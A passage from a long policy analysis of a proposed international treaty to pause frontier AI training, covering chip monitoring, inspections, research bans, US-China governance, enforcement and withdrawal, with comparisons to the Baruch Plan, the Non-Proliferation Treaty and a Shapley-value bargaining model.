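Authorities would begin with the biggest sites, and because a few of these hold most of the chips, most chips would come under monitoring early. On the first day, authorities would start monitoring every cluster with more computing power than 10,000 H100s and send staff to stop anyone from removing chips. They would cover clusters above 1,000 H100s by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. Scher and colleagues expect the search for the smallest clusters to take two years, although their legal text gives states only 120 days to register everything.

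Officials would look for the chips using compulsory declarations, sales records, satellite images and interviews with the technicians who build data centers. They would also check electricity use. One H100 draws about as much power as an average American home, so a large data center needs as much as a town or small city. Inspectors might also visit aluminum smelters, which use enough power to hide a data center's consumption.

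Large data centers could stay where they were, under private ownership. Owners of smaller clusters would move their chips to monitored buildings and use them remotely, much as cloud computing customers already do. Each state would update its register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as working until officials had certified its destruction. Monitors would follow new chips from the factory to the data center, which is practical because a handful of companies dominate the supply chain. Any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

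After locating the chips, inspectors would have to establish what they were being used for. Running an existing model would be legal, but training a large new one would not. Inspectors would have to tell the two apart within hours, because a data center with 100,000 H100s could complete a banned training run in less than three hours.

One way to tell training apart from running a model is to restrict the connections between groups of chips. In a large training run, the chips must constantly exchange updates to the model, whereas chips that only run a model exchange much less. Slow connections would therefore make training very inefficient but leave ordinary use almost unaffected. Operators could also declare the computations they have carried out, so that inspectors can repeat a sample and compare the results. Cameras, power meters and resident inspectors would provide further checks. If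 all this failed to show what a site was doing, its operator would have to switch the chips off.

In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk given before the draft came out, Scher (2025) described the technology as early-stage research and wondered whether slow connections would still work if developers got better at training models across scattered sites. Chips that could reliably report on their own use, even when their owner wanted to deceive inspectors, might take two to five years to develop. Until then, the agreement would depend on people with physical access, including foreign inspectors. Military and intelligence sites could have less intrusive checks, which would make the agreement easier for governments to accept but would give them an obvious place to cheat.

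### Inspections and the suspicion of cheating

A government might also build a data center without declaring it. Any member that suspected this could request a challenge inspection, a visit at short notice. If the agreement's governing council approved, the host would have 24 hours to admit the inspectors, and in the meantime officials could search people and vehicles leaving the site. Both the host and the accuser would have to accept the inspection team. No member would have to allow more than 20 such visits a year unless the council changed the limit.

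But the council has to approve the visit unanimously, and its first members are the United States and China. Either could block an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for this procedure, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of that treaty's council votes to stop it.

Each power could at least learn something from the other's refusal, and would still have its own satellites and spies. The draft forbids members to interfere with such monitoring and requires them to offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

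Critics doubt that this would be enough. In the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* (2026), Muhammad Amir argues that a freeze fails as soon as one side suspects the other of cheating, because each gives up an advantage trusting that its rival is doing the same. Nuclear inspectors can examine visible facilities and rare materials, but AI depends on data, algorithms, chips and talent spread across the world economy. Amir also points out that within a year of the United States restricting sales of advanced chips to China, the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was making 7-nanometer chips for a Huawei phone. He prefers rules that would benefit a state whether or not its rivals followed them, such as human control over lethal force and hotlines for crises.

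How much a party could achieve by cheating depends on how large a cluster it could hide. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find sites with around 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect serious difficulty finding those with fewer than 100. By their figures, a hidden cluster of 1,000 could exceed the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in 12 days but would need almost eight months to match the compute used to train GPT-4. A cluster of 100 would need more than six years to do so. Larger hidden clusters are a concern partly because, by their estimate, smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

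Amir is probably right that some cheating would escape notice, but a freeze wouldn't necessarily collapse at the first suspicion. In the payoff model, a 59 percent chance of detection was enough to deter two equal powers from cheating when the risk of catastrophe was 2 percent. Inspectors and spies might well reach that level for the large data centers that frontier training now requires. They would be much less likely to reach it if a few hundred chips were enough to build something dangerous. None of Amir's preferred rules would stop a dangerous training run either.

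### Restricting research

The number of chips a cheat needs depends on its algorithms. If the compute required for a given capability kept falling threefold each year, after five years a legal run of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what now takes about 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly twelve times the compute that went into GPT-4. MIRI thinks the recent trend is faster still. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone reduced the compute needed by a factor of about seven.

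The draft therefore restricts research as well as training. The restrictions cover research into better methods of training general-purpose AI, ways to train models across scattered sites, more efficient AI chips and better ways to manufacture them. Officials would classify each line of research as either prohibited or controlled, which means permitted under monitoring. Members could not fund, host, teach or publish prohibited research, and each would need a national agency to punish people who carried it out. Work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would remain unrestricted.

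Monitored training runs could use only methods on an approved list. If inspectors found an unfamiliar technique in the code, that would be evidence of banned research. American and Chinese officials would also interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in organizations that seemed likely to break the rules.

Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential. Governments could plausibly keep track of that many people. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and a small group with ordinary equipment could develop a new approach without attracting attention. In his talk, Scher called verifying the research ban one of the plan's weak points.

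A commenter on MIRI's explanation of the limits raised the more extreme possibility that superintelligence might take only 10²⁰ FLOP, or about 27 hours on one H100. A cap on compute would then be very hard to enforce. Nobody knows whether so little compute could be enough. A research ban would reduce the chance that someone finds out, but would not eliminate it.

AI progress since the draft came out has made a compute cap look weaker. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, driven by reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. These models can improve their answers by using more compute when they respond, but the draft's limits count only training compute.

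The draft also allows existing models to keep running. Scher and colleagues thought this was acceptable because, as of August 2025, those models did not seem able to speed up AI research substantially. If they could, inspectors would have to check what people were using them for, which is harder and more intrusive than checking for large training runs. METR's November review of Anthropic's models suggests that such checks may already be necessary. A version signed today would probably need rules on using existing models for AI research.

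A research ban could also slow the safety work that a pause is meant to make time for. Some safety researchers want to keep building stronger models, carefully, up to the most capable ones people can still control. They expect to learn more from experiments on such models and to use them as research assistants. MIRI's researchers reply that the early models may be too weak to solve the safety problem, and that models strong enough to solve it may be too dangerous to trust. Under the draft, a safety team could ask permission to exceed the training limits, but either major power could refuse.

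The value of a halt would depend largely on how long it lasted. Over several decades, safety research might still produce a solution, even at a slower pace. If the agreement collapsed after five years, countries could resume the race with better chips and little progress on safety. Critics also dispute whether the draft has an adequate plan for ending the halt.

### Two powers in charge

The United States and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council and would be its only initial members. The council could act only if both countries agreed. They would appoint the head of a technical body, which would coordinate inspections and keep the limits up to date. The head could tighten a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

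An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, has the same training limits but a different system of governance, which gives other countries much more influence. It appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book that argues for a halt.

| | Earlier treaty text | November 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Council | 15 members: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states | The United States and China at first |
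| Council decisions | Usually by majority | By consensus |
| Other members | One vote each in a conference that sets policy and the budget | No vote |
| Runs of 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | An international agency decides, and 30 days without an answer normally counts as approval | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve in writing |
| Information about these runs | The agency keeps it confidential unless it finds a violation | Goes to the United States and China |
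| Costs | All members contribute | Council members contribute |

Under the current draft, a university in Brazil that wanted to train a medium-sized model would need signatures from an American and a Chinese inspector, either of whom could refuse. The two governments would receive all the information the technical body collected, and they could limit the world's annual production of AI chips. They could also amend the agreement by themselves, and the amendments would bind the other members without further ratification.

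Unanimity protects each power from being outvoted, but the terms would affect them differently. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement cedes the American lead in AI. American companies could keep their existing models but could not build on their advantage. Members would also normally approve sales of AI chips to one another, so the United States would largely have to give up its restrictions on selling them to China.

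In return, the United States would gain a veto over China's imports of chipmaking equipment, including imports from third countries. The research ban would also restrict China's efforts to make better AI chips itself. China could therefore buy chips more easily but would find it harder to become independent of foreign suppliers. Its response to these terms would help show whether it feared superintelligence or mainly wanted time to catch up.

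Other members could request inspections, complain about violations, propose amendments and attend a review conference every three years. The council could invite them to its discussions or give them seats, but only if both powers agreed. Scher and colleagues argue that a small council can respond faster and that the arrangement reflects where power lies. They accept that countries such as the other permanent members of the Security Council would join only if it suited their interests. France, India or Britain would have good reason to demand a seat before accepting obligations that the United States and China could rewrite.

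None of the draft's fifteen articles specifies which states, or how many, must ratify the agreement before it takes effect. Under the Vienna Convention's default rule, every negotiating state would then have to consent, so each additional country invited to the negotiations could prevent the agreement from taking effect. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, poses another problem because China does not accept it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could admit inspectors under a side agreement, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

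### What outsiders would gain or lose

The United States and China could not stop AI development for long by themselves. Scher and colleagues estimate that if both paused without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next competitor would probably catch up in a couple of years.

Countries outside the agreement could undermine it without building superintelligence. MIRI notes in a post that they could attract researchers from member states, host secret projects or continue to improve algorithms. Their companies could also undercut firms that had to pay for inspections. Each country that stayed out would make monitoring more expensive for members.

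The incentives for joining are mostly access to computing power and help with costs. Members could own AI chips and buy new ones under supervision. MIRI also proposes giving them time on the coalition's computing clusters for socially useful work, and having richer members give poorer ones technical help and pay part of their costs. The United States and China would do the most expensive early monitoring, so countries that joined later would have less to pay for.

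Countries that stayed out would normally be unable to buy AI chips or the equipment to make them. Members could ban imports of these countries' AI services, restrict their supplies of raw materials and impose sanctions. If that was not enough, members could stop them from renting computing power in member states or using AI models hosted there. The non-members' existing chips would gradually wear out or become obsolete.

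The draft's penalties are much more definite than its rewards. Its articles exclude non-members from the chip trade and make the council members pay the regular budget, but none obliges anyone to provide technical help or a set amount of computing time. A country with few chips and little AI industry would accept supervision by two foreign powers in return for benefits it could not legally claim. Its main reason to join might be fear of being cut off from chips. Its government could reasonably ask for the promised help in writing before signing.

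### From sanctions to force

Under the draft, when a member is accused of breaking the rules, the states involved first exchange questions. The accused state must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the council then finds a violation, it can order closer monitoring, make the state surrender hardware or call for sanctions. However, the council acts by consensus, so it would be unlikely to rule against the United States or China.

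Each member could also act on its own if it had credible evidence that anyone, inside or outside the agreement, was trying to build superintelligence. It would normally begin with trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. If those failed, or if there was no time, it could sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize the chips or destroy the hardware by military force. The draft calls these "Protective Actions".

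Such an action would have to be necessary and proportionate. The state taking it would have to publish its reasons and the conditions for stopping, and could not use the operation to annex territory or overthrow a government. Other members would promise not to retaliate. The council would review the action, but the state would not need permission beforehand.

This is the draft's most dangerous provision because an outside state would not have agreed to accept an attack, and it might have nuclear weapons or nuclear-armed allies. The draft cites the right of self-defense in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article applies "if an armed attack occurs", and it is hard to count a training run as an armed attack.

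Scher and colleagues reply that states already use force against threats of this kind, as Israel and the United States did when they bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. They think clear rules would deter dangerous projects and make force harder to abuse. Abecassis has described the agreement as a defensive military coalition, and points to former enemies who allied against an urgent common threat.

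Rules of this kind could reduce the risk of war among governments that agreed that frontier AI is dangerous. A government that thought the danger was imaginary would see rivals claiming the right to bomb its data centers, and might respond by hiding them or defending them better. The threat of a strike is also much more credible against a weak state than between the two powers that lead the coalition. An American strike on Chinese data centers, or a Chinese strike on American ones, could start the kind of war the agreement is supposed to prevent.

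### Leaving the agreement

Under MIRI's draft, a member could withdraw if it decided that extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests, a condition taken from earlier arms treaties. It would have to give 12 months' notice, three times as long as Finke recommends. The draft uses the longer period to disarm the departing state.

During those 12 months, the state would have to destroy its covered chips and advanced chipmaking equipment or transfer them to a place the council approved. After leaving, it would still face the threat of force if it tried to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that withdrawal is hard to control, since sanctions did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

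A small country might comply, but it is difficult to imagine an American president giving up America's AI hardware on terms that needed China's approval, or a Chinese leader accepting the equivalent. A major power could keep its chips, expel the inspectors and begin a banned training run the same day. To guard against that, Scher and colleagues mention switches that would let each power permanently disable the other's chips, locks that would stop chips from working without regular approval from several countries, and moving important data centers to third countries. They left all three out of the draft to keep its demands to a minimum.

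## Two attempts at nuclear control: the Baruch Plan and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

A country that leads in a dangerous technology will want proof that its rival is complying before it gives anything up, but the rival will want the leader to give something up before it reveals its own secrets. The United States and the Soviet Union failed to solve this problem in 1946, when only the Americans had atomic bombs. In 1968 they and Britain offered other countries a different bargain, the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which is still in force.

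People who design AI agreements borrow from both cases. The 2023 draft *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* takes some of its principles from the NPT. Scher and colleagues also borrow from older treaties, but they caution that a precedent shows only that states can adopt a measure, not that it will work.

### The American offer

In January 1946 the United Nations created an Atomic Energy Commission of twelve countries to find a way to confine atomic energy to peaceful uses. The American proposal grew out of a report that the State Department released in March. A group of consultants that included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer wrote the report for a committee led by Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official.

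The consultants thought that inspection alone would fail, because most steps toward a nuclear power station are also steps toward a bomb. They proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium and run every plant that could help to make a weapon. Any such plant in national hands would then be a violation, so inspectors would not have to guess at a state's intentions. The authority would spread its plants among many countries, so that no state would gain a great advantage if the system collapsed and governments seized the plants on their territory. The consultants estimated that a state that seized its plants would need about a year to build a threatening number of bombs, according to *The Baruch Plan*, a study for the US Congress (Wu, 1972). Other states could use that year to stop it, by war if necessary.

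Part of the plan depended on the consultants' hope that nuclear fuel could be "denatured" by mixing in another isotope, which would leave it fit for power stations but hard to use in bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, point out that scientists criticized the idea almost at once and that it never worked as hoped. A pause treaty would carry a similar risk if it relied on chips to report their own use before anyone had shown that such chips could resist tampering.

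President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American plan. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the report and changed it to leave more of the mining and refining to private companies and to punish violators.

Under the UN Charter, the Security Council could punish a state only if all five of its permanent members agreed, so the Soviet Union could have blocked any penalty against itself. Baruch wanted to remove the veto in atomic matters. "The bomb does not wait upon debate," he told the Commission on June 14 (*The Baruch Plan*, 1946, reproduced by Atomic Archive). His proposal reversed the position the United States had taken in the Charter negotiations a year earlier, when it insisted on a veto because it would not let others send American troops into action without its consent.

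### Who gives up what first

Baruch's speech put American disarmament at the end of a series of steps, with no dates. The authority would begin by surveying the world's uranium and thorium and bringing them under its control. The United States would release more information after the treaty was ratified and hand over its facilities stage by stage. It would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only when the whole system was working and punishments were in place.

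Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed almost exactly the opposite order.

| | American plan | Soviet plan |
|---|---|---|
| First step | Survey and control of uranium and thorium | Treaty banning atomic weapons |
| Existing bombs | Disposal once the control system works, with no date | Destruction within three months |
| Dangerous plants | International ownership or management | National ownership |
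| Inspection | Free access for the authority's staff | A committee to study the question; later, periodic visits |
| Punishment | Penalties in the treaty, with no veto | National laws, with the Security Council veto intact |

Either order of steps left one side exposed. Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, objected that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play, American ignorance of its atomic research and of its uranium. Baruch's plan would make it reveal both before the United States decided whether to continue. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because the United States could withdraw partway through, having given up very little.

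The Soviet order of steps was no fairer, because the United States had sent most of its wartime army home and was relying on the bomb, while the Soviet Union had kept large forces in Europe. Vannevar Bush, who had overseen American wartime science, warned that giving up the bomb in a single step would leave the Soviets stronger. Truman wrote to Baruch that the country should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that others couldn't arm.

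A standard remedy is to trade in small steps. Suppose each side has to give up something it values at 100. If both do so in ten equal steps, a side that is cheated loses at most 10 before it can stop. Baruch's order would have had the Soviets give up most of their 100 before the Americans gave up much, and Gromyko's would have done the reverse.

But some concessions are hard to divide or impossible to take back. The United States could have rebuilt a bomb it had destroyed, because its engineers would still have known how. The Soviet Union could not have made the locations of its atomic plants secret again after revealing them, and its leaders had reason to fear that inspectors would produce a list of targets for a preventive attack.

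Acheson's consultants had foreseen some of this. They agreed that control would have to be introduced in stages, but thought it bad tactics for the Americans to write the stages down in advance, because that would imply distrust and make the plan look American. They added a section on stages only because Acheson's committee insisted.

### The vote and the collapse

On December 30, 1946, the Commission voted ten to none to approve a report based largely on the American plan, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet abstention was enough to defeat the plan, because the report went next to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Council sent the report back for more work.

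In the autumn of 1948 the General Assembly endorsed the majority's plan by 40 votes to 6, with 4 abstentions, but its resolution was not binding. In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its own bomb, ending the American monopoly that the negotiations were meant to deal with. The talks continued until that November.

Historians mostly agree that the plan had little chance of success. Stalin had ordered a crash program to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented the plan. In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, David Holloway quotes Gromyko, who judged forty years later that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb and knew that Truman would not give up his. Zaidi and Dafoe think that by the middle of 1946 the American government was also negotiating mainly for propaganda. In their view, any one of several causes would have been enough to make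 the plan fail. One was that any inspection thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have looked to Soviet leaders like a threat to the survival of their state.

Scholars agree less about how much the Americans contributed to the plan's failure. Wu criticizes them for relying too heavily on a technical plan and neglecting what the Soviets needed. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have saved it. They consider much larger changes instead, such as Stalin dying in the autumn of 1945, which one historian thinks might have brought more accommodating leaders to power. Historians also disagree about Baruch's motives. Some attribute his changes to vanity, caution and a businessman's dislike of public ownership, while Shane Maddock calls the plan an obvious propaganda ploy.

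The importance of the veto is also disputed. It took up much of the debate, and Wu treats it as a major obstacle, but Acheson, Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann argued at the time that it hardly mattered. If a great power broke the treaty, they reasoned, the only real punishment would be war, and a UN vote would not decide that. This seems right, and the same reasoning applies to MIRI's draft, where a council veto would not stop either power from acting alone.

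Accounts of Soviet flexibility differ as well. OSTI's *international control*, a history from the US Department of Energy, describes six months in which neither side showed any inclination to change its stated position, but the cables in Holloway's Wilson Center article show some movement. In November 1946, after the Americans had attacked the Soviet position for leaving out control, Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international control with special inspection bodies. Holloway warns that this doesn't mean Stalin thought an agreement was possible or even desirable. Given the Soviet crash program to build a bomb, he was more likely looking for a better answer to the criticism than ready to make a deal.

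### A monopoly of four years and a lead of months

According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (a 2025 review), one lesson researchers draw from 1946 is that rivals will not see a plan as fair if it locks in one country's technological advantage. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work the review covers, conclude that the Soviets rejected the Baruch Plan because it looked like an attempt to lock in the American lead. China would likely reject an American proposal to freeze AI with the United States permanently ahead for the same reason.

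MIRI's draft has nearly the opposite problem to the Baruch Plan, since the leading country would have to stop large training runs before inspectors knew everything the country behind it had. Baruch's colleagues would have found that sequence unacceptable, and American senators might too.

In one respect, though, the question of who goes first is easier for AI. Both powers could stop training on the same day, and neither would have to destroy anything. If the agreement broke down a month later, the leader would still have its chips, its staff and its best models. Satellites can already see China's largest data centers, so China would also reveal less by declaring them than Stalin would have by declaring his atomic plants. Irreversible concessions, such as handing over a model's weights or disclosing secret military clusters, could come later. An agreement that began with reversible steps on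 both sides would require much less trust than either proposal of 1946.

Negotiators of an AI treaty would have much less time. In 1944 Bush and his colleague James Conant expected the atomic lead to last three or four years at most, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, and the Soviet test proved them right. Even if the American lead in AI is seven months, talks as long as those of 1946 to 1949 would last almost six times that long. Negotiators would have to either work very fast or agree on a temporary freeze while they talked, which neither side offered in 1946.

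How long American officials expected their lead to last also affected whether they wanted a deal. Bush and Conant thought the monopoly would be brief and favored international control. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, thought the Soviets lacked the industry and uranium to catch up soon, and opposed giving up the bomb. An American president who believed China could stay months behind for years, or fall further behind, would have similar grounds for refusing a pause.

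International ownership would be much harder to arrange for AI than for nuclear plants. In 1946 there was hardly any civilian nuclear industry, so Baruch could propose handing dangerous plants to an international authority without closing down anyone's business. Private companies already own most AI data centers, and more than a billion people use the services they run. The consultants' rule that a dangerous plant under national control is itself a violation would not work for AI, because the same chips can both run a medical chatbot and train a forbidden model.

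AI also has no equivalent of a nuclear test. American aircraft picked up radioactive dust from the Soviet test within days, leaving no reasonable doubt that the American monopoly was over. A dangerous AI model might look like its predecessor from the outside, and even its developer might not recognize what it could do. In 1946, governments had seen the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki and still did not accept international control, so warnings about a danger that nobody has seen may persuade them even less.

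The best argument on the other side is that a bomb does not threaten its owner. Stalin could expect an atomic weapon to make him safer, but a government that believed it might lose control of superintelligence could not expect the same, which is why a joint pause is attractive in the payoff model when the risk is high. Zaidi and Dafoe also think that AI accidents are probably harder to prevent than nuclear weapons accidents, because AI systems can adapt. The analogy with 1946 is therefore most discouraging if the two governments see AI mainly as a weapon.

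### The bargain of 1968

By 1964 Britain, France and China had also tested nuclear weapons. President Kennedy had worried publicly that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have them in the 1970s. The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to prevent this, which led to the NPT. It opened for signature in July 1968 and took effect in March 1970, after its three sponsors (the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain) and 40 other states had ratified it.

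The treaty divides its members into two classes. A nuclear-weapon state is one that exploded a nuclear device before January 1, 1967, which means the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Every other member joins as a non-nuclear-weapon state.

Under Article II, non-nuclear members promise not to make nuclear weapons, acquire them or seek help in making them. Article III requires them to accept inspections of their nuclear material by the International Atomic Energy Agency. In return, Article IV recognizes their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and members promise to facilitate the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information for that purpose. Article VI commits all members to pursue "negotiations in good faith" on an early end to the arms race and on nuclear disarmament.

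The NPT required the weaker side, the states without nuclear weapons, to act first. A country such as Sweden had to give up the option of a bomb as soon as it joined, and inspectors could check that it had. Article VI required the nuclear powers only to negotiate on disarmament, with no deadline, numerical targets or inspections. Even this was a concession, since the American and Soviet drafts of August 1967 had mentioned disarmament only in the preamble. The article was added after pressure from Mexico and other non-nuclear states.

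India thought the bargain unfair and never signed. Since 1965 it had pressed for a balance of obligations between states with and without nuclear weapons, and it argued that the treaty stopped new countries from getting bombs while letting the existing five build as many as they liked. India had also lost a war to China in 1962, China had tested a bomb two years later, and no nuclear power would give India a firm guarantee of protection. India also objected to the ban on "peaceful" nuclear explosions, which engineers then hoped to use to dig canals and harbors. In 1974 it carried out what it called a peaceful explosion, using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for civilian purposes.

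Brazil wanted the Non-Proliferation Treaty to allow nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes. West Germany, Italy and Japan worried that inspectors would steal commercial secrets and that their nuclear industries would fall behind those of the weapon states, which did not have to accept inspections. France and China did not join until 1992, and Israel and Pakistan never joined.

### Twenty-five years, then forever

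The first American and Soviet drafts would have made the Non-Proliferation Treaty permanent. Italy, West Germany and others did not want to give up the option of a bomb forever, because they could not know what the world would look like in thirty years or whether the nuclear powers would keep their commitments. As a compromise, Article X required a conference after 25 years, where a majority of members would decide whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods.

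This gave the non-nuclear states bargaining power that grew as the date approached. When the conference met in New York in April 1995, the United States, its allies and Russia wanted the treaty to last indefinitely. Indonesia and a group of other states proposed renewing it for successive 25-year periods, which would have kept the nuclear powers under pressure. Arab governments objected to making the treaty permanent while Israel had nuclear weapons and remained outside it.

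Canada gathered more than 100 sponsors for indefinite extension, enough to win a vote. But a treaty that many members had accepted only after losing a vote would have been weaker, and the conference president, Jayantha Dhanapala of Sri Lanka, looked for a deal that everyone could tolerate. South Africa, which had recently dismantled its own nuclear weapons, supplied much of the idea for it. The members made the treaty permanent without a vote and adopted several other texts at the same time:

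- a stronger process for reviewing the treaty every five years
- a set of disarmament goals, which included a test ban treaty by 1996, early talks on ending the production of nuclear material for weapons, and "systematic and progressive efforts" to reduce arsenals
- a resolution calling for a Middle East free of nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction.

The extension was unconditional. If the nuclear powers failed to meet the goals, the treaty would continue anyway.

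### What the nuclear powers delivered

The record since then is mixed. Diplomats finished the text of the test ban by its 1996 deadline, but it has never entered into force. China had tested a weapon three days after the 1995 conference closed, and France announced a new series of tests a month later. Serious negotiations on nuclear material have never begun. The Middle East still has no nuclear-weapon-free zone, and disagreement over a conference to discuss one prevented the 2015 review from reaching consensus.

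The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the world had nearly 40,000 nuclear warheads in 1968, about 70,000 at the peak in the mid-1980s and roughly 12,000 in recent years. Defenders of the nuclear powers can point to the fall of more than four-fifths from the peak. But the total rose for most of the first two decades that Article VI was in force, and the cuts came mainly from agreements between Washington and Moscow as the Cold War ended. Those agreements have lapsed, and, as the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *Is the Non-Proliferation Treaty heading toward its twilight years?* notes, American and Russian arsenals have no agreed limits for the first time since 1972.

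The 2026 review conference showed how little the non-nuclear states can now get from the nuclear powers. It was the third in a row that failed to agree on a final text. In *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, Flatoff and Kimball (2026) report that the five nuclear powers, despite their quarrels, worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft. The last version called only for "constructive dialogue" that could "facilitate future arms control discussions". Other states kept language supporting the test ban, which the United States had tried to delete.

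The nuclear powers have therefore kept only part of their promises, and have done least where the promise had no deadline. It is hard to know whether a fixed treaty term would have made them do more. In 2000, five years after the treaty's indefinite extension, they still agreed to an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals, so the other members had kept some influence. But those members could no longer let the treaty expire if the nuclear powers failed to act on such commitments.

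Defenders of the treaty might reply that it was worth having anyway. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than Kennedy feared, and a country that gives up the bomb is safer if its neighbors do the same. The treaty has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* (2026). North Korea is the only country that joined and later tested a weapon, which it did after announcing its withdrawal. The treaty probably deserves some of the credit, although American and Soviet protection of their allies gave many countries another reason not to build a bomb.

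The treatment of individual states is less encouraging. In 2008 the main nuclear suppliers exempted India from their export rules, so it gained much of the civilian trade that Article IV promises to members while keeping its weapons and staying outside the treaty. Iran is a member, but the International Atomic Energy Agency's board found it in breach of its inspection agreement, and the United States and Israel bombed nuclear sites that were under inspection. Flatoff and Kimball report that Iran objected when the 2026 conference dropped language condemning the attacks, while the United States insisted on stating that Iran could never have a nuclear weapon. A government deciding whether to let inspectors into its data centers might doubt that joining a treaty would protect it.

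### Two classes of states in an AI treaty

A pause could create a similar division even if the treaty's text did not mention one. If a treaty stopped new training but let existing models run, nearly all of the best models would remain American or Chinese. India's 1968 complaint would then apply almost unchanged. The parallel is imperfect because the NPT did not stop the five nuclear-weapon states from building better bombs, whereas a pause would require the United States and China to stop improving their models too.

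The line between the classes would be harder to draw for AI than for nuclear weapons, where whether a country had exploded a device before 1967 was a matter of fact. Negotiators defining a "frontier AI state" would have to choose a level of compute or a test score, and better algorithms could make either out of date within a year or two.

Article IV would be harder to copy as well. Nuclear inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium. Most power stations use fuel enriched to between 3 and 5 percent, while weapons usually need about 90 percent, so inspectors have a wide range in which to detect enrichment beyond what most power stations need. Even so, India's reactor showed how civilian help could contribute to a weapons program. AI chips have no such measurable difference between peaceful and dangerous uses. A treaty that rewarded countries with chips would give them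 the means to break it. Giving them remote access to models in monitored data centers would carry less of that risk, but the owners could cut them off.

The NPT's timetable would be far too slow for an AI pause. Its members had to wait 25 years to vote on its future, and they review it only every five years. An AI pause reviewed that rarely could miss several generations of algorithms and chips. Countries that agreed to a pause in return for money, access or a say in decisions would do better to copy the NPT's original fixed term than its indefinite extension in 1995. They could agree to a year or two at a time and make each renewal depend on whether the promised benefits had arrived. The risk is that a treaty that needs repeated renewal can also lapse by accident during a dispute about something else, much as the 2026 review conference's final document failed over Iran.

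## What smaller states gain by withholding consent: the ozone, test-ban and pandemic treaties

Countries without nuclear weapons had the most influence over the Non-Proliferation Treaty when its sponsors needed something from them, first their signatures and later their votes on extending it. Countries without frontier AI could be in a similar position in talks on a pause. Any of them could refuse to join until the major powers promised it money, computing time or a seat on the council. How much it got would depend on how well the others could manage without it.

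### What a veto is worth

Suppose states A, B and C are negotiating a treaty worth 90 points to them in total, which they can divide as they like through side payments. One way to measure each state's bargaining power is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953. If the states join one at a time, each gets credit for the points it adds by joining. Its Shapley value is the average of that credit over every possible order of joining.

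If the treaty needs all three states to work, the first two to join add nothing and the last adds the full 90. The states can join in six orders, and each comes last in two of them, so each has a Shapley value of 2 × 90/6, or 30.

Now suppose A and B can make a treaty worth 80 without C, while C can achieve nothing with only one of them. C adds 10 points if it joins last, as it does in two of the six possible orders, and nothing if it joins earlier, so its Shapley value is 2 × 10/6, or about 3.3. C can claim at most 10, because A and B would rather go ahead alone than give it more.

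A state is also in a weak position if another can take its place. If A needs one partner, and B and C would do equally well, A's Shapley value is 60 and the other two have 15 each. They might get even less if A let them compete for the deal. But if B and C agreed to join only together, A and the bloc would each have a value of 45.

| What the treaty requires | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three states | 30 | 30 | 30 |
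| A and B, with C adding 10 | 43.3 | 43.3 | 3.3 |
| A and either B or C | 60 | 15 | 15 |
| A and a bloc of B and C | 45 | 22.5 | 22.5 |

These values are averages, and real bargaining can be more lopsided. An indispensable state that cares little about the treaty can hold out for much more than 30, because the others have more to lose if the talks fail.

Withholding consent becomes dangerous when many states try it. Suppose a treaty worth 90 points needs ten small states, and each asks for 10 points. Their demands add up to 100, so no treaty results. Even if they asked for 8 each, they would leave only 10 points for the major powers, which would bear most of the burden of a pause. Each small state also has a reason to sign last, when its refusal would do the most damage.

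### China, India and the ozone fund

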